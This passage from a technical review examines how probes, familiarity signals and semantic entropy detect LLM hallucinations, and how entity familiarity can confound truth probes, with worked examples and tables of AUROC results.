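In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues distinguish associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, from unassociated hallucinations, which depend little on the subject's name. For example, "Barack Obama" often appears with "Chicago" in training text. The paper treats "Chicago" as the right ending for "Barack Obama studied in the city of". (He taught there and studied elsewhere, but a sentence about his teaching would make the same point.) A model may use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, which is an associated hallucination. If a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland, the hallucination is unassociated.

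The experiments instead used the father, mother, spouse and birth date of people in Wikidata. Each of these facts has a single right answer that is hard to guess from the person's name. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is".

To sort the wrong answers, Cheang and colleagues ran each prompt again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later tokens could not get information from it. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the block. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

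$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

where *t* runs over all tokens. It is zero if the block changes nothing, in which case the model would have given much the same answer about anyone. It is largest if the model favors completely different tokens once it cannot use the name. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

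| Model | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations thus made up 16% of LLaMA's errors. This share depends on the threshold, which is a convention, and on how popular the people in the questions are. It was about 1% for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known people, associated hallucinations will make up a larger share of errors in practice than in the dataset.

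### How well probes detect each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They also tested the probability of the answer and the person's Wikipedia page views as signals, neither of which requires access to the activations. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

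| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did, so most of that success requires no more than knowing how obscure the person is. For associated hallucinations, page views were no better than guessing. Results for Mistral were similar, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63 at the last token. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of Mistral scores for activations at the name and for page views, but unassociated hallucinations are much easier to detect in both.)

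An AUROC of 0.69 is of little practical use. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe for associated hallucinations flagged 60% of them and 32% of correct answers. The most popular group had 52 correct answers for every 14 associated hallucinations. At the same rates, the probe would flag about 8 of the 14 hallucinations and 17 of the 52 correct answers, so two thirds of its warnings would be false. The probe for unassociated hallucinations flagged 87% of them and only 7.5% of correct answers.

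A single overall score can hide this weakness. If a share *w* of the errors are associated, the AUROC of any one detector on all errors is the weighted average

$$A = w\,A_{assoc} + (1-w)\,A_{unassoc}$$

When 16% of hallucinations are associated, a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. It would look reliable despite being weak on one error in six. A detector trained on both kinds may do worse, because adding associated hallucinations to the training data lowered the AUROC for unassociated ones from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

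The activations at the last token help explain the difference. In early layers, they are similar for all prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the average has fallen to about 0.2 both among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated ones. Information about a person moves the activation in a direction particular to that person. When little of this information reaches the last token, the activation mostly reflects the wording that the prompts share, so the unassociated hallucinations form a cluster that a probe can find easily. The associated ones are scattered among the correct answers.

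Familiarity can therefore reveal when the model made up an answer because it had little information about the subject, but not when it had plenty of information and selected the wrong piece.

### How much follows from the sorting

Part of this result is circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They sorted the errors by blocking attention to the name, so this attention is expected to matter only for associated hallucinations. For independent evidence, they corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token instead. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, and affected unassociated hallucinations less.

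The test at the name is less independent than it seems, because information about the name can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. An answer that changes a lot when the model can't attend to the name will probably also change when the activations at the name are corrupted.

The sorting also affects the AUROCs. By definition, the model makes little use of the name in unassociated hallucinations and heavy use of it in associated ones, so measuring that use helps a probe detect only the first kind. But page views played no part in the sorting, and their scores of 0.87 and 0.48 show that the two kinds of error also differ in how well known the subject is. The sorting can't explain why the probes did so poorly on associated hallucinations either. If the activations clearly distinguished right answers in some other way, a probe could have learned to use that difference however the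 errors were sorted.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can fine-tune a model to decline questions it would get wrong, instead of attaching a detector. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and another to decline 1,000 that had led to associated ones. They also trained both copies to give the model's original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly.

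On new questions, the copy trained on unassociated hallucinations declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, and 29.5% of those that the original model had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline questions about familiar people that the original model had answered wrongly than those it had answered correctly.

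The copy trained on associated hallucinations declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations, and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the scattered activations, which leave the model no common pattern to learn. Training a model to decline questions about obscure people is therefore unlikely to stop it from saying that Obama was born in Chicago.

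### Signals just before the answer

A signal that forms after the model has processed the whole question might predict errors better than name recognition does. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2. They used the residual stream at the marker that ends the prompt and opens the model's turn. They removed questions that the model declined to answer, and left out basketball players because it declined almost every question about them.

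For each SAE latent, they compared its activations before correct and wrong answers using the t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\mu_{correct} - \mu_{wrong}}{\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{correct}^2}{n_{correct}} + \frac{\sigma_{wrong}^2}{n_{wrong}}}}$$

where μ is the average activation, σ its standard deviation and *n* the number of answers. The statistic is far from zero when the averages differ by much more than chance variation would produce. As in their search for entity latents, they preferred a latent that worked for every type of entity over one that worked very well for only some.

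The best latent, in layer 13 of 18, predicted errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, it is active in passages about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, rather than the unfamiliarity of a name. Ferrando and colleagues found similar latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

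The AUROC of 0.732 covers all errors together, so it doesn't show whether the latent predicts errors that familiarity misses. The latent may do well only on errors about unfamiliar entities. But leaving out questions the model declined probably removed many of the easiest cases, so the AUROC may understate how well the latent detects missing knowledge. Splitting the errors as Cheang and colleagues did, and testing the entity latents on the same questions, would show whether the later signal adds anything.

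The probes of Tamoyan and colleagues address the same problem more directly, because their labels apply to single facts rather than whole entities. Beyond a minimum size, using a larger model didn't make forgotten facts much easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.896 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 for the 9-billion-parameter version, and it ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 across Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters.

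These scores also pool facts about many entities. A probe could reach them by detecting obscure entities, or by learning that the model recalls some kinds of attribute more easily than others. Showing that the probe detects which facts the model can't recall about a familiar entity would require comparing recalled and unrecalled facts about the same entity, while controlling for the difficulty of each kind of fact.

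Obeso and colleagues (2025), whose work Brzezinka cites, extended the use of the familiarity signal from short questions to long texts, detecting made-up entities while the model is still writing. Because this method checks the entities in the model's text, it may miss false statements about familiar ones, such as "Obama was born in Chicago".

### A familiarity gate and semantic entropy

A gate is a rule for choosing whether to accept a model's answer, decline to answer, or look the fact up elsewhere. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never decline by themselves, so an external gate could decline for them. Brzezinka tested whether his familiarity probe would work well as a gate, using 240 real and 80 invented entities left out of the probe's training data.

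He compared it with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, another language model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of answers in group *c*. If five answers all agree, the entropy is 0, and if each has a different meaning, it is log 5, or about 1.61. The method needs five answers and a second model, whereas the familiarity probe gives its score before the model has written anything.

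To measure a gate, Brzezinka ranked the entities from most to least trusted. If *eᵢ* is 1 when the model is wrong about the entity in place *i* and 0 when it is right, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

This is the error rate among the *k* most trusted entities, averaged over every *k*. With two right and two wrong answers, it is 0.21 if the right ones are ranked first and 0.79 if they are ranked last. The table also gives the AUROC for predicting errors on the real entities, where the model counted as wrong if most of its five answers were wrong.

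| Model | AUROC, familiarity | AUROC, semantic entropy | Average error, familiarity | Average error, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.764 | 0.805 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.722 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.409 | 0.761 | 0.712 | 0.381 |

For the three models that never decline, the two gates are close, with average errors of 0.825 for familiarity and 0.817 for semantic entropy. The comparison somewhat favors the familiarity probe, because the average error counts every invented entity as an error and the probe was built to detect invented names. The probe separates real from invented names much better than semantic entropy, whose AUROC on that task was between 0.48 and 0.75.

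A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful gate. Qwen3-14B, for example, was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities. Familiarity separated those 7 from the rest well, but even in the most popular tenth of entities, only 16% of Qwen's answers were correct. A gate that accepted only the most familiar names would still let through mostly wrong answers. A gate could help more with Bielik-11B, whose accuracy rises from 6% in the least popular tenth to 68% in the most popular.

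A gate based on page views might work just as well in practice as one based on the probe. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after he accounted for page views and entity type. He also reports that the probe made a better gate than popularity for Bielik, but the average error he gives is higher for the probe (0.662) than for popularity (0.606).

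### When refusals count as correct

Familiarity seems to fail completely on Gemma-4-12B, where its AUROC of 0.409 is worse than guessing. The reason is how the answers were scored. Gemma often declines, and the language model that judged the answers usually scored a refusal as correct. (The paper puts the share at about 88% in one place and at 327 of 543 refusals, or 60%, in another.)

Suppose Gemma declines to describe an obscure writer and gives the wrong birthplace for a famous one. This scoring counts the refusal as correct and the birthplace as an error, so familiarity appears to predict errors. The gate then raises the error rate because it tends to select names that Gemma tries to answer questions about. Under this scoring, the average error is 0.712 with the familiarity gate and 0.60 without any gate.

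The same scoring also inflates semantic entropy's results. A model that refuses to answer five times in a row gives five answers with the same meaning, so its entropy is low, which predicts a correct answer, and the judge counts most of the refusals as correct. Semantic entropy's lead across the four models, 0.708 against 0.797, almost disappears without Gemma.

When Brzezinka removed the refusals, Gemma's error rate rose to about 0.90, and none of the gates separated right from wrong answers well. Gemma answered questions about 149 entities but was mostly right about only 13, which is too few to say whether familiarity predicts its errors. An evaluation of a model that sometimes declines should report separately how often it answers and how often those answers are right, because otherwise a model can seem accurate when it rarely answers.

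### Errors about famous athletes

Brzezinka's smaller dataset includes 42 athletes who are famous in Poland, so it allows a closer look at errors about familiar names. The Bielik models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Under a lenient rubric that allowed omissions but not invented titles, the number of athletes for whom all five answers were correct rose from 6 in the smallest model to 16, 24 and 33 in the larger ones. Accuracy therefore improved greatly with size, but the probe that distinguished famous athletes from invented ones was already almost perfect in the smallest model.

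Brzezinka tried to predict which of the famous athletes a model would get wrong. In Bielik-11B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.929, but only nine athletes counted as wrong. In the smallest model, requiring only three correct answers out of five divided the athletes more evenly, and the AUROC was 0.584. Results for other models and cutoffs were inconsistent. With 42 athletes and many layers to choose from, a fairly high score can arise by chance. Brzezinka considers the results mostly negative.

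He concludes that semantic entropy succeeds where his dispersion measure fails, because it predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But he tested semantic entropy on all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, and dispersion only on the famous ones. In the larger group, knowing who is famous is already a great help. Under the strict scoring used there, Bielik-11B was fully correct about 19 athletes, all of them famous, and wrong about 23 famous and 84 unfamiliar ones. A score that only separated famous athletes from the rest would have an AUROC of

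$$\frac{84 \times 1 + 23 \times 0.5}{107} \approx 0.89$$

which is slightly higher than semantic entropy's 0.87. This result therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy can detect errors about famous people. Cheang and colleagues tested something similar with the two kinds of error kept apart. They sampled five answers per prompt and scored how consistent they were, which gave an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. A model that wrongly associates Obama's birth with Chicago may well say so every time.

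Asking the model to check a claim in words may work better for familiar subjects. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite true sentences into false ones and then judge both. It caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step about its stored knowledge. With step-by-step reasoning, it caught a larger share of the false sentences about popular subjects. Across 20 groups of sentences divided by subject popularity, the rank correlation between popularity and the share caught was 0.574.

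This suggests that a model can sometimes recall a fact that contradicts a false claim about a familiar subject. But the model had changed one phrase in each of these sentences to make it false, so they may be easier to detect than its natural mistakes. It detected fewer than 40% of the false sentences about people and entertainment, compared with over 80% for geography and companies. Cheang and colleagues asked only about people, so their associated hallucinations may be harder to detect too. Newer models may do considerably better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

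### Whether the remaining signal reflects truth

LLaMA's last-token probe was weak on associated hallucinations, but its AUROC of 0.69 was clearly above chance. The probe might have detected some trace of whether the answer was true, though it could have detected several other things instead.

One possibility comes from the sorting rule. Every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while the correct answers include all those below that average. Suppose that half of the correct answers are below it, and that the other half depend on the name about as much as the associated hallucinations do. A perfect measure of dependence on the name would then rank a random associated hallucination above a random correct answer with probability

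$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

This score is higher than that of any of the probes, and it uses no information about truth. The real share of correct answers below the average may differ, and a probe would measure dependence imperfectly, but this explanation could account for a score of 0.69.

The type of question could also help a probe predict wrong answers. The prompts mention the father, mother, spouse or birth date before the person's name, so the activations at the name can already encode the question type. If LLaMA gets spouses right more often than mothers, a probe can use that difference. At the last token, the probe used activations from the final layer, which largely determine the next token, so it could learn that some answers, such as very common first names, are more often wrong.

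Finally, a probe might detect how much the model knows about a person, which would be a signal closer to knowledge than to truth. Page views had an AUROC of only 0.48 on associated hallucinations, but they are a crude measure of what the model knows. Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted a model's accuracy much better than page views did.

A fairer test would compare correct answers with associated hallucinations about the same people, matching the answers by how much they depend on the name. For example, it could use people whose spouse a model names correctly and whose mother it gets wrong, along with people for whom the reverse is true, so that the type of question doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. If a probe still scored well above 0.5, familiarity could not be the reason, because the person would be equally familiar in both questions.

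## How familiarity can enter a truth probe

If a truth probe's training data mentions well-known entities more often in true statements than in false ones, familiarity helps predict the label, and the probe's direction will partly reflect familiarity. A simple mathematical model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how large this effect can be.

### A worked example

Suppose the activation at the end of a statement is

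$$x = k f + y t + \varepsilon$$

where *f* (familiarity) and *t* (truth) are vectors of length 1 at right angles. The number *k* is 4 if the model recognizes the entity and 0 if it does not, *y* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and ε is random noise with variance σ² in every direction. Familiarity and truth are therefore completely separate in the activations.

The dataset is half true and half false, but 75% of the true statements and only 25% of the false ones concern known entities. The average of *k* is then 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, and the difference of means is

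$$\theta = (3f + t) - (f - t) = 2f + 2t$$

The probe's cosine with *f* is 2/√8 ≈ 0.71, the same as with *t*. The dataset's imbalance alone aligns the probe with familiarity as closely as with truth.

Marks and Tegmark use a correction for the case where the test data resemble the training data. They multiply the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which gives Fisher's linear discriminant. In the example, *k* varies within each class with a variance of 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 3, so the corrected direction is

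$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\theta = \frac{2}{3+\sigma^2} f + \frac{2}{\sigma^2} t \qquad \cos(w,f) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^4 + (3+\sigma^2)^2}}$$

The table gives the average score of each kind of statement, rescaled to whole numbers. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of the true and false statements.

| | Difference of means | Discriminant, σ² = 1 | Discriminant, σ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
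| Formula for the score | *k* + *y* | *k* + 4*y* | 3*k* + 4*y* |
| True, known entity | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| False, known entity | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| True, unknown entity | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| False, unknown entity | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Threshold | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cosine with *f* | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Without noise, the difference of means puts every false statement about a known entity on the true side of the threshold and every true statement about an unknown entity on the false side. It classifies 75% of the dataset correctly, no better than calling a statement true whenever the name is familiar. Yet its AUROC is 0.94, because it misranks only the pairs that combine a true statement about an unknown entity with a false one about a known entity, which make up 6% of all pairs. A probe with this problem can therefore still have a high AUROC on new data with the same imbalance.

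The discriminant reduces the leak because familiarity varies a lot within each class, which makes it a less reliable clue than truth. Some leak remains because familiarity still helps when the truth signal is noisy. With a noise variance of 1, the discriminant misclassifies 13% of the dataset, while a probe that used only *t* would misclassify 16%. But it misclassifies 31% of false statements about known entities and true statements about unknown entities, compared with 7% of the rest. Once the noise variance exceeds 3, the averages of those two groups are again on the wrong side of the threshold.

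A common adjustment to the discriminant makes the leak larger. With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a constant λ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$$

This affects the probe's direction in the same way as extra noise. In three chat models, the probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance within a class. In the worked example with a noise variance of 1 and thousands of dimensions, that choice would raise the cosine with *f* from 0.24 to 0.37.

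If true and false statements concern known entities equally often, the familiarity terms cancel and the difference of means is 2*t*. The discriminant then also points along *t*. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation differs between classes. Balancing makes average familiarity equal for true and false statements, so a linear probe cannot predict truth from the familiarity coordinate alone.

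With a smaller imbalance of 55% and 45% instead of 75% and 25%, the cosine between the difference of means and *f* is still 0.20.

Balancing also can't change the angle between truth and familiarity inside the model. Suppose the cosine between *f* and *t* is *c*, and the probe learns *t* from statements about known entities only, as with Marks and Tegmark's large cities. The training scores are 4*c* + 1 and 4*c* − 1, so the threshold is 4*c*. A true statement about an unknown entity scores 1. If *c* is above 0.25, the probe will classify every statement about an unknown entity as false, even though its training data had no imbalance.

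### Subjects and objects that occur together

Familiarity can confound a truth probe even when each city in the dataset appears in one true statement and one false one. "Tokyo" and "Japan" occur together in text far more often than "Tokyo" and "Peru", so the probe may detect a familiar pair rather than a true claim. Marks and Tegmark call this possibility "close association".

To include it in the worked example, add a direction *a* for association at right angles to the others. Let the truth signal have strength *T* and the association signal strength *A*. In statements such as *The city of Tokyo is in Japan*, true pairs are also associated pairs, and the difference of means is 2*Tt* + 2*Aa*. With the word "not" added, the associated pairs become the false ones, and the difference is 2*Tt* − 2*Aa*. The cosine between these two directions is

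$$\frac{T^2 - A^2}{T^2 + A^2}$$

The cosine similarity between the direction from false to true statements and the corresponding direction for their negations is −1 if the model represents only association, 0 if it represents association and truth equally strongly, and 1 if it represents only truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the two directions for statements about cities were opposite in early layers, perpendicular somewhat later, and aligned in later layers. This order would be expected if the model first represents which words belong together and then represents the meaning of the whole sentence.

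Training a probe on statements together with their opposites cancels the association terms and leaves only truth. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposite statements to the training data made probes generalize better, both for cities and for comparisons of numbers. The steering results were mixed. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated city statements raised the effect of steering with the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the model treats false statements as it treats true ones. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain the drop.

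Whether association should count as a confound is debatable. A model learns that Tokyo is in Japan from texts that mention both, and Merullo and colleagues found that such joint mentions correlate with a cleaner internal representation of the fact. A model that combined association with the word "not" would also pass the negation test. Statements such as "Obama was born in Chicago", where association and truth diverge without a negation, are therefore more informative.

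### A truth signal that grows with familiarity

The worked example so far assumes that the truth signal is equally strong for every entity. It may instead grow with familiarity:

$$x = k f + y k t + \varepsilon$$

If the classes are balanced and half of each class is about known entities, the difference of means is 4*t*. This is at a right angle to *f*, so the probe contains no familiarity direction, but it still separates true from false statements only when the entity is known. Without noise, the score is +4 for true statements about known entities, −4 for false ones, and 0 for every statement about an unknown entity.

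The probe's overall AUROC is 0.875, even though it performs at chance on half of the data. Its scores don't correlate with familiarity, since known entities get high and low scores equally often. Only the absolute value of the score shows whether the entity is known.

If truth signals rest on stored facts, as the toy transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests, this dependence may be unavoidable, unlike the leak from an unbalanced dataset. The probe scores statements about an obscure town near zero because it detects no truth signal, but a lie detector with a threshold slightly above zero would report every such statement as false.

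### Why correctness labels are the most exposed

Whoever builds a dataset of true and false statements chooses which entities appear in each group. For a correctness probe, the groups depend instead on which questions the model answers correctly, and models are correct more often about familiar entities. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that LLaMA-3-8B has an accuracy of 52% for the most popular subjects and 5% for the least popular. At those accuracies, in a dataset with equal numbers of questions from the two groups, popular subjects would appear in 91% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. This 57-point gap is larger than the 50-point gap in the worked example.

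Brzezinka points to earlier findings that factual accuracy correlates with both the popularity of an entity and how often entities occur together in the training text, so correctness labels can reflect both. Many correctness probes also use activations from before the model answers. There is no statement yet to be true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever predicts a correct answer.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) separates information about the question from information about the model. A probe could learn that yes-or-no questions are easier than open ones, or that the model does better in science than in history, without detecting whether the model knows a particular fact. Faulty answer keys also create shortcuts. One dataset accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, although he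 also worked in other fields. If correct answers are often missing from the key for one type of question, the probe learns to predict errors for that type.

Seo and colleagues estimate the model's contribution by taking the probe's full score and subtracting the score that question information achieves alone. This would remove only part of familiarity, because an entity's fame is the same for every model but recognition differs between models. The subtraction can also understate the model's contribution if the model's information overlaps with the question information. In the worked example without noise, a probe could reach an AUROC of 1.0 using truth alone, but the subtraction would leave only 0.25 for truth because familiarity alone reaches 0.75.

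Labels based on a model's answers can also depend on refusals. Sadeghi and Becker labeled a question "unknown" if none of six answers was correct. Each model declined to answer between 68% and 92% of its "unknown" questions, so the resulting difference of means mostly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly.

A researcher could remove much of the imbalance by asking the model several questions about each entity and keeping only entities with both right and wrong answers. This excludes entities for which all the answers are right or all are wrong, where familiarity would matter most.

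### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the cosine between a truth direction and a familiarity direction. Both must come from the same layer and token position, since a property's direction can differ between layers and positions. Ferrando and colleagues took their familiarity signal from the last token of the name, but Marks and Tegmark took their truth direction from the full stop, so comparing the two would first require finding a familiarity direction at the full stop. Cosines between unrelated directions in *d* dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*.

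An unbalanced dataset can produce a cosine far above this level. If a researcher computed both directions from the dataset in the worked example, the familiarity direction would be 4*f* + *t*, because most statements about known entities are true. Its cosine with the truth direction 2*f* + 2*t* would be 0.86, even though *f* and *t* are at right angles.

A low cosine also doesn't show that two directions detect different things. Galeone and colleagues built two directions with a cosine of only 0.11, yet both separated real from invented entities almost perfectly. Differences in the wording of the training prompts can also lower the cosine. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means directions in ten models for whether a prompt announces an evaluation. Directions from two halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different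 wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. If familiarity and truth directions depend on wording to a similar degree, a cosine of 0.3 between them could indicate substantial overlap.

The result also depends on whether one compares probe weights or differences of means. Sadeghi and Becker use an identity from the statistics of brain imaging,

$$\Sigma_h w \propto \theta$$

where *w* is the discriminant and Σ_h is the covariance of all activations, with both classes pooled. The weights *w* show how the score changes if one coordinate changes, while θ shows how the two classes differ on average. With a noise variance of 1, the cosine with *f* is 0.24 for *w* and 0.71 for θ. The first number answers the question of how far familiarity alone can move the probe's score.

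Testing each probe on the other's task avoids comparing vectors from different constructions. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the difference-of-means probe from the worked example has an AUROC of 0.75 for truth and 1.0 for familiarity, so this supposed truth probe detects familiarity better than truth. The test set must be balanced because, on the original data, even a probe that used only *t* would separate known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.75. Cross-testing also misses a truth signal that grows with familiarity, unless the researcher looks at the size of the scores.

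Picking the best layer and accepting a direction with either sign also raises the baseline for such tests above an AUROC of 0.5. Noël rebuilt published evaluation-awareness directions using randomly flipped labels, and the rebuilt directions reached 70–116% of the published scores, measured as distance from 0.5. A cross-test should therefore include directions built the same way from shuffled labels.

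Another approach is to erase familiarity from the activations and test whether a truth probe still works. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, makes the averages for known and unknown entities equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* projects onto the direction that correlates with the familiarity label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Simply projecting a direction out of the activations is a different operation, but *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two agree when the activations average zero and already vary equally in all directions.

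Erasing the difference between known and unknown entities can make a truth probe perform worse even if the probe never used familiarity. In the unbalanced dataset, this difference is 4*f* + *t*, so erasing it also removes some truth information. The only score then available to a linear probe is 4*y* − *k*. With a noise variance of 1, erasure lowers the AUROC for truth from 0.92, for a probe that used only *t*, to 0.83. A researcher could easily mistake this drop for evidence that the probe depended on familiarity.

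The erasure is also incomplete. Among true statements, the remaining score averages 0 for known entities and 4 for unknown ones, and the gap is the same among false statements. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if two labels are associated, no method can make one of them linearly unreadable both in the whole dataset and within each class of the other label while keeping a linear signal for the other. They tested this on images, including hospital scans in which patients with a chest tube usually have a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the chest tube was still detectable among scans with the same diagnosis.

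Their alternative removes the differences within each class. In the worked example, it would compare known with unknown entities separately among true and false statements, find a difference of 4*f* in both, and remove *f* but leave *t* unchanged. Like LEACE, it guarantees only that linear probes fail on the data used to fit it. A truth signal that grows with familiarity would remain after either method, and the truth probe would still fail on unknown entities.

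To test the model rather than the probe, a researcher can steer the model by adding a familiarity direction to its activations and check whether its verdict on a statement changes. Reading the truth probe at the same layer gives no new information, because its score changes by the steering strength times *w · f*, which is already known from the probe's weights and the familiarity direction. Reading the probe at a later layer shows whether the model turns the added familiarity into a truth signal.

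A failed steering test is hard to interpret because the best direction for detection may be a poor one for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference-of-means direction did. A successful test is also inconclusive, because added familiarity might make the model more likely to commit to any answer. In Gemma-4-12B, a familiarity direction controlled refusal even though its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.14.

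### Crossing truth with familiarity

All of these measures are easier to interpret if the dataset contains true and false statements about both known and unknown entities in equal numbers. If μ_TK is the average activation for true statements about known entities, μ_FU the average for false ones about unknown entities, and so on, three differences separate the effects:

$$\text{familiarity} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{TK} + \mu_{FK} - \mu_{TU} - \mu_{FU})$$

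$$\text{truth} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{TK} + \mu_{TU} - \mu_{FK} - \mu_{FU})$$

$$\text{interaction} = (\mu_{TK} - \mu_{FK}) - (\mu_{TU} - \mu_{FU})$$

In the worked example these are 4*f*, 2*t* and 0. If the truth signal grows with familiarity, they become 4*f*, 4*t* and 8*t*, and the interaction shows this dependence, which a cosine would not show.

Overall AUROC is too coarse a test of an existing probe. He and colleagues split the AUROC by the groups that the two examples in each pair come from. Grouping examples by truth and familiarity gives four comparisons. The table shows them without noise for the difference-of-means probe from the unbalanced dataset and for a probe on a truth signal that grows with familiarity.

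| True statement about | False statement about | Probe from unbalanced data | Truth signal grows with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| known entity | known entity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| known entity | unknown entity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| unknown entity | known entity | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| unknown entity | unknown entity | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All pairs | | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The third row detects whether familiarity has leaked into the probe, and the fourth detects a probe that can only guess about unknown entities. Neither row would detect a probe that relies on co-occurrence, so the design also needs negated statements, or false statements whose subject and object often occur together.

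True statements about unknown entities are the hardest group to fill. Invented names cannot supply them, because no statement that places an invented city such as Torvekal in a country is true. Using invented names only in false statements would severely unbalance the dataset. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* estimates familiarity from the probability of object tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, its estimates were 0.248 for true city statements, 0.240 for false ones and 0.021 for statements with synthetic names. True and false city statements are similarly familiar, but a probe trained to separate true statements from all others could use the much lower familiarity of the synthetic ones.

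Real but obscure entities such as Paide can fill all four groups. But if a model has learned nothing about Paide, no probe can beat chance on statements about its country, except by using clues such as the spelling. If the model has learned the country, Paide is not fully unknown. A useful test therefore needs entities with several degrees of familiarity, measured separately in each model, including some that are only weakly familiar but about which the model has learned at least one fact.

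## Experiments that set truth and familiarity against each other

No published study appears to compare a familiarity direction with a standard truth direction, whether by cosine similarity, by testing each direction on the other's task, or by erasing one and retraining a probe for the other. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of truth probes whose datasets happen to include invented names, negated statements, new topics or facts the model may not know.

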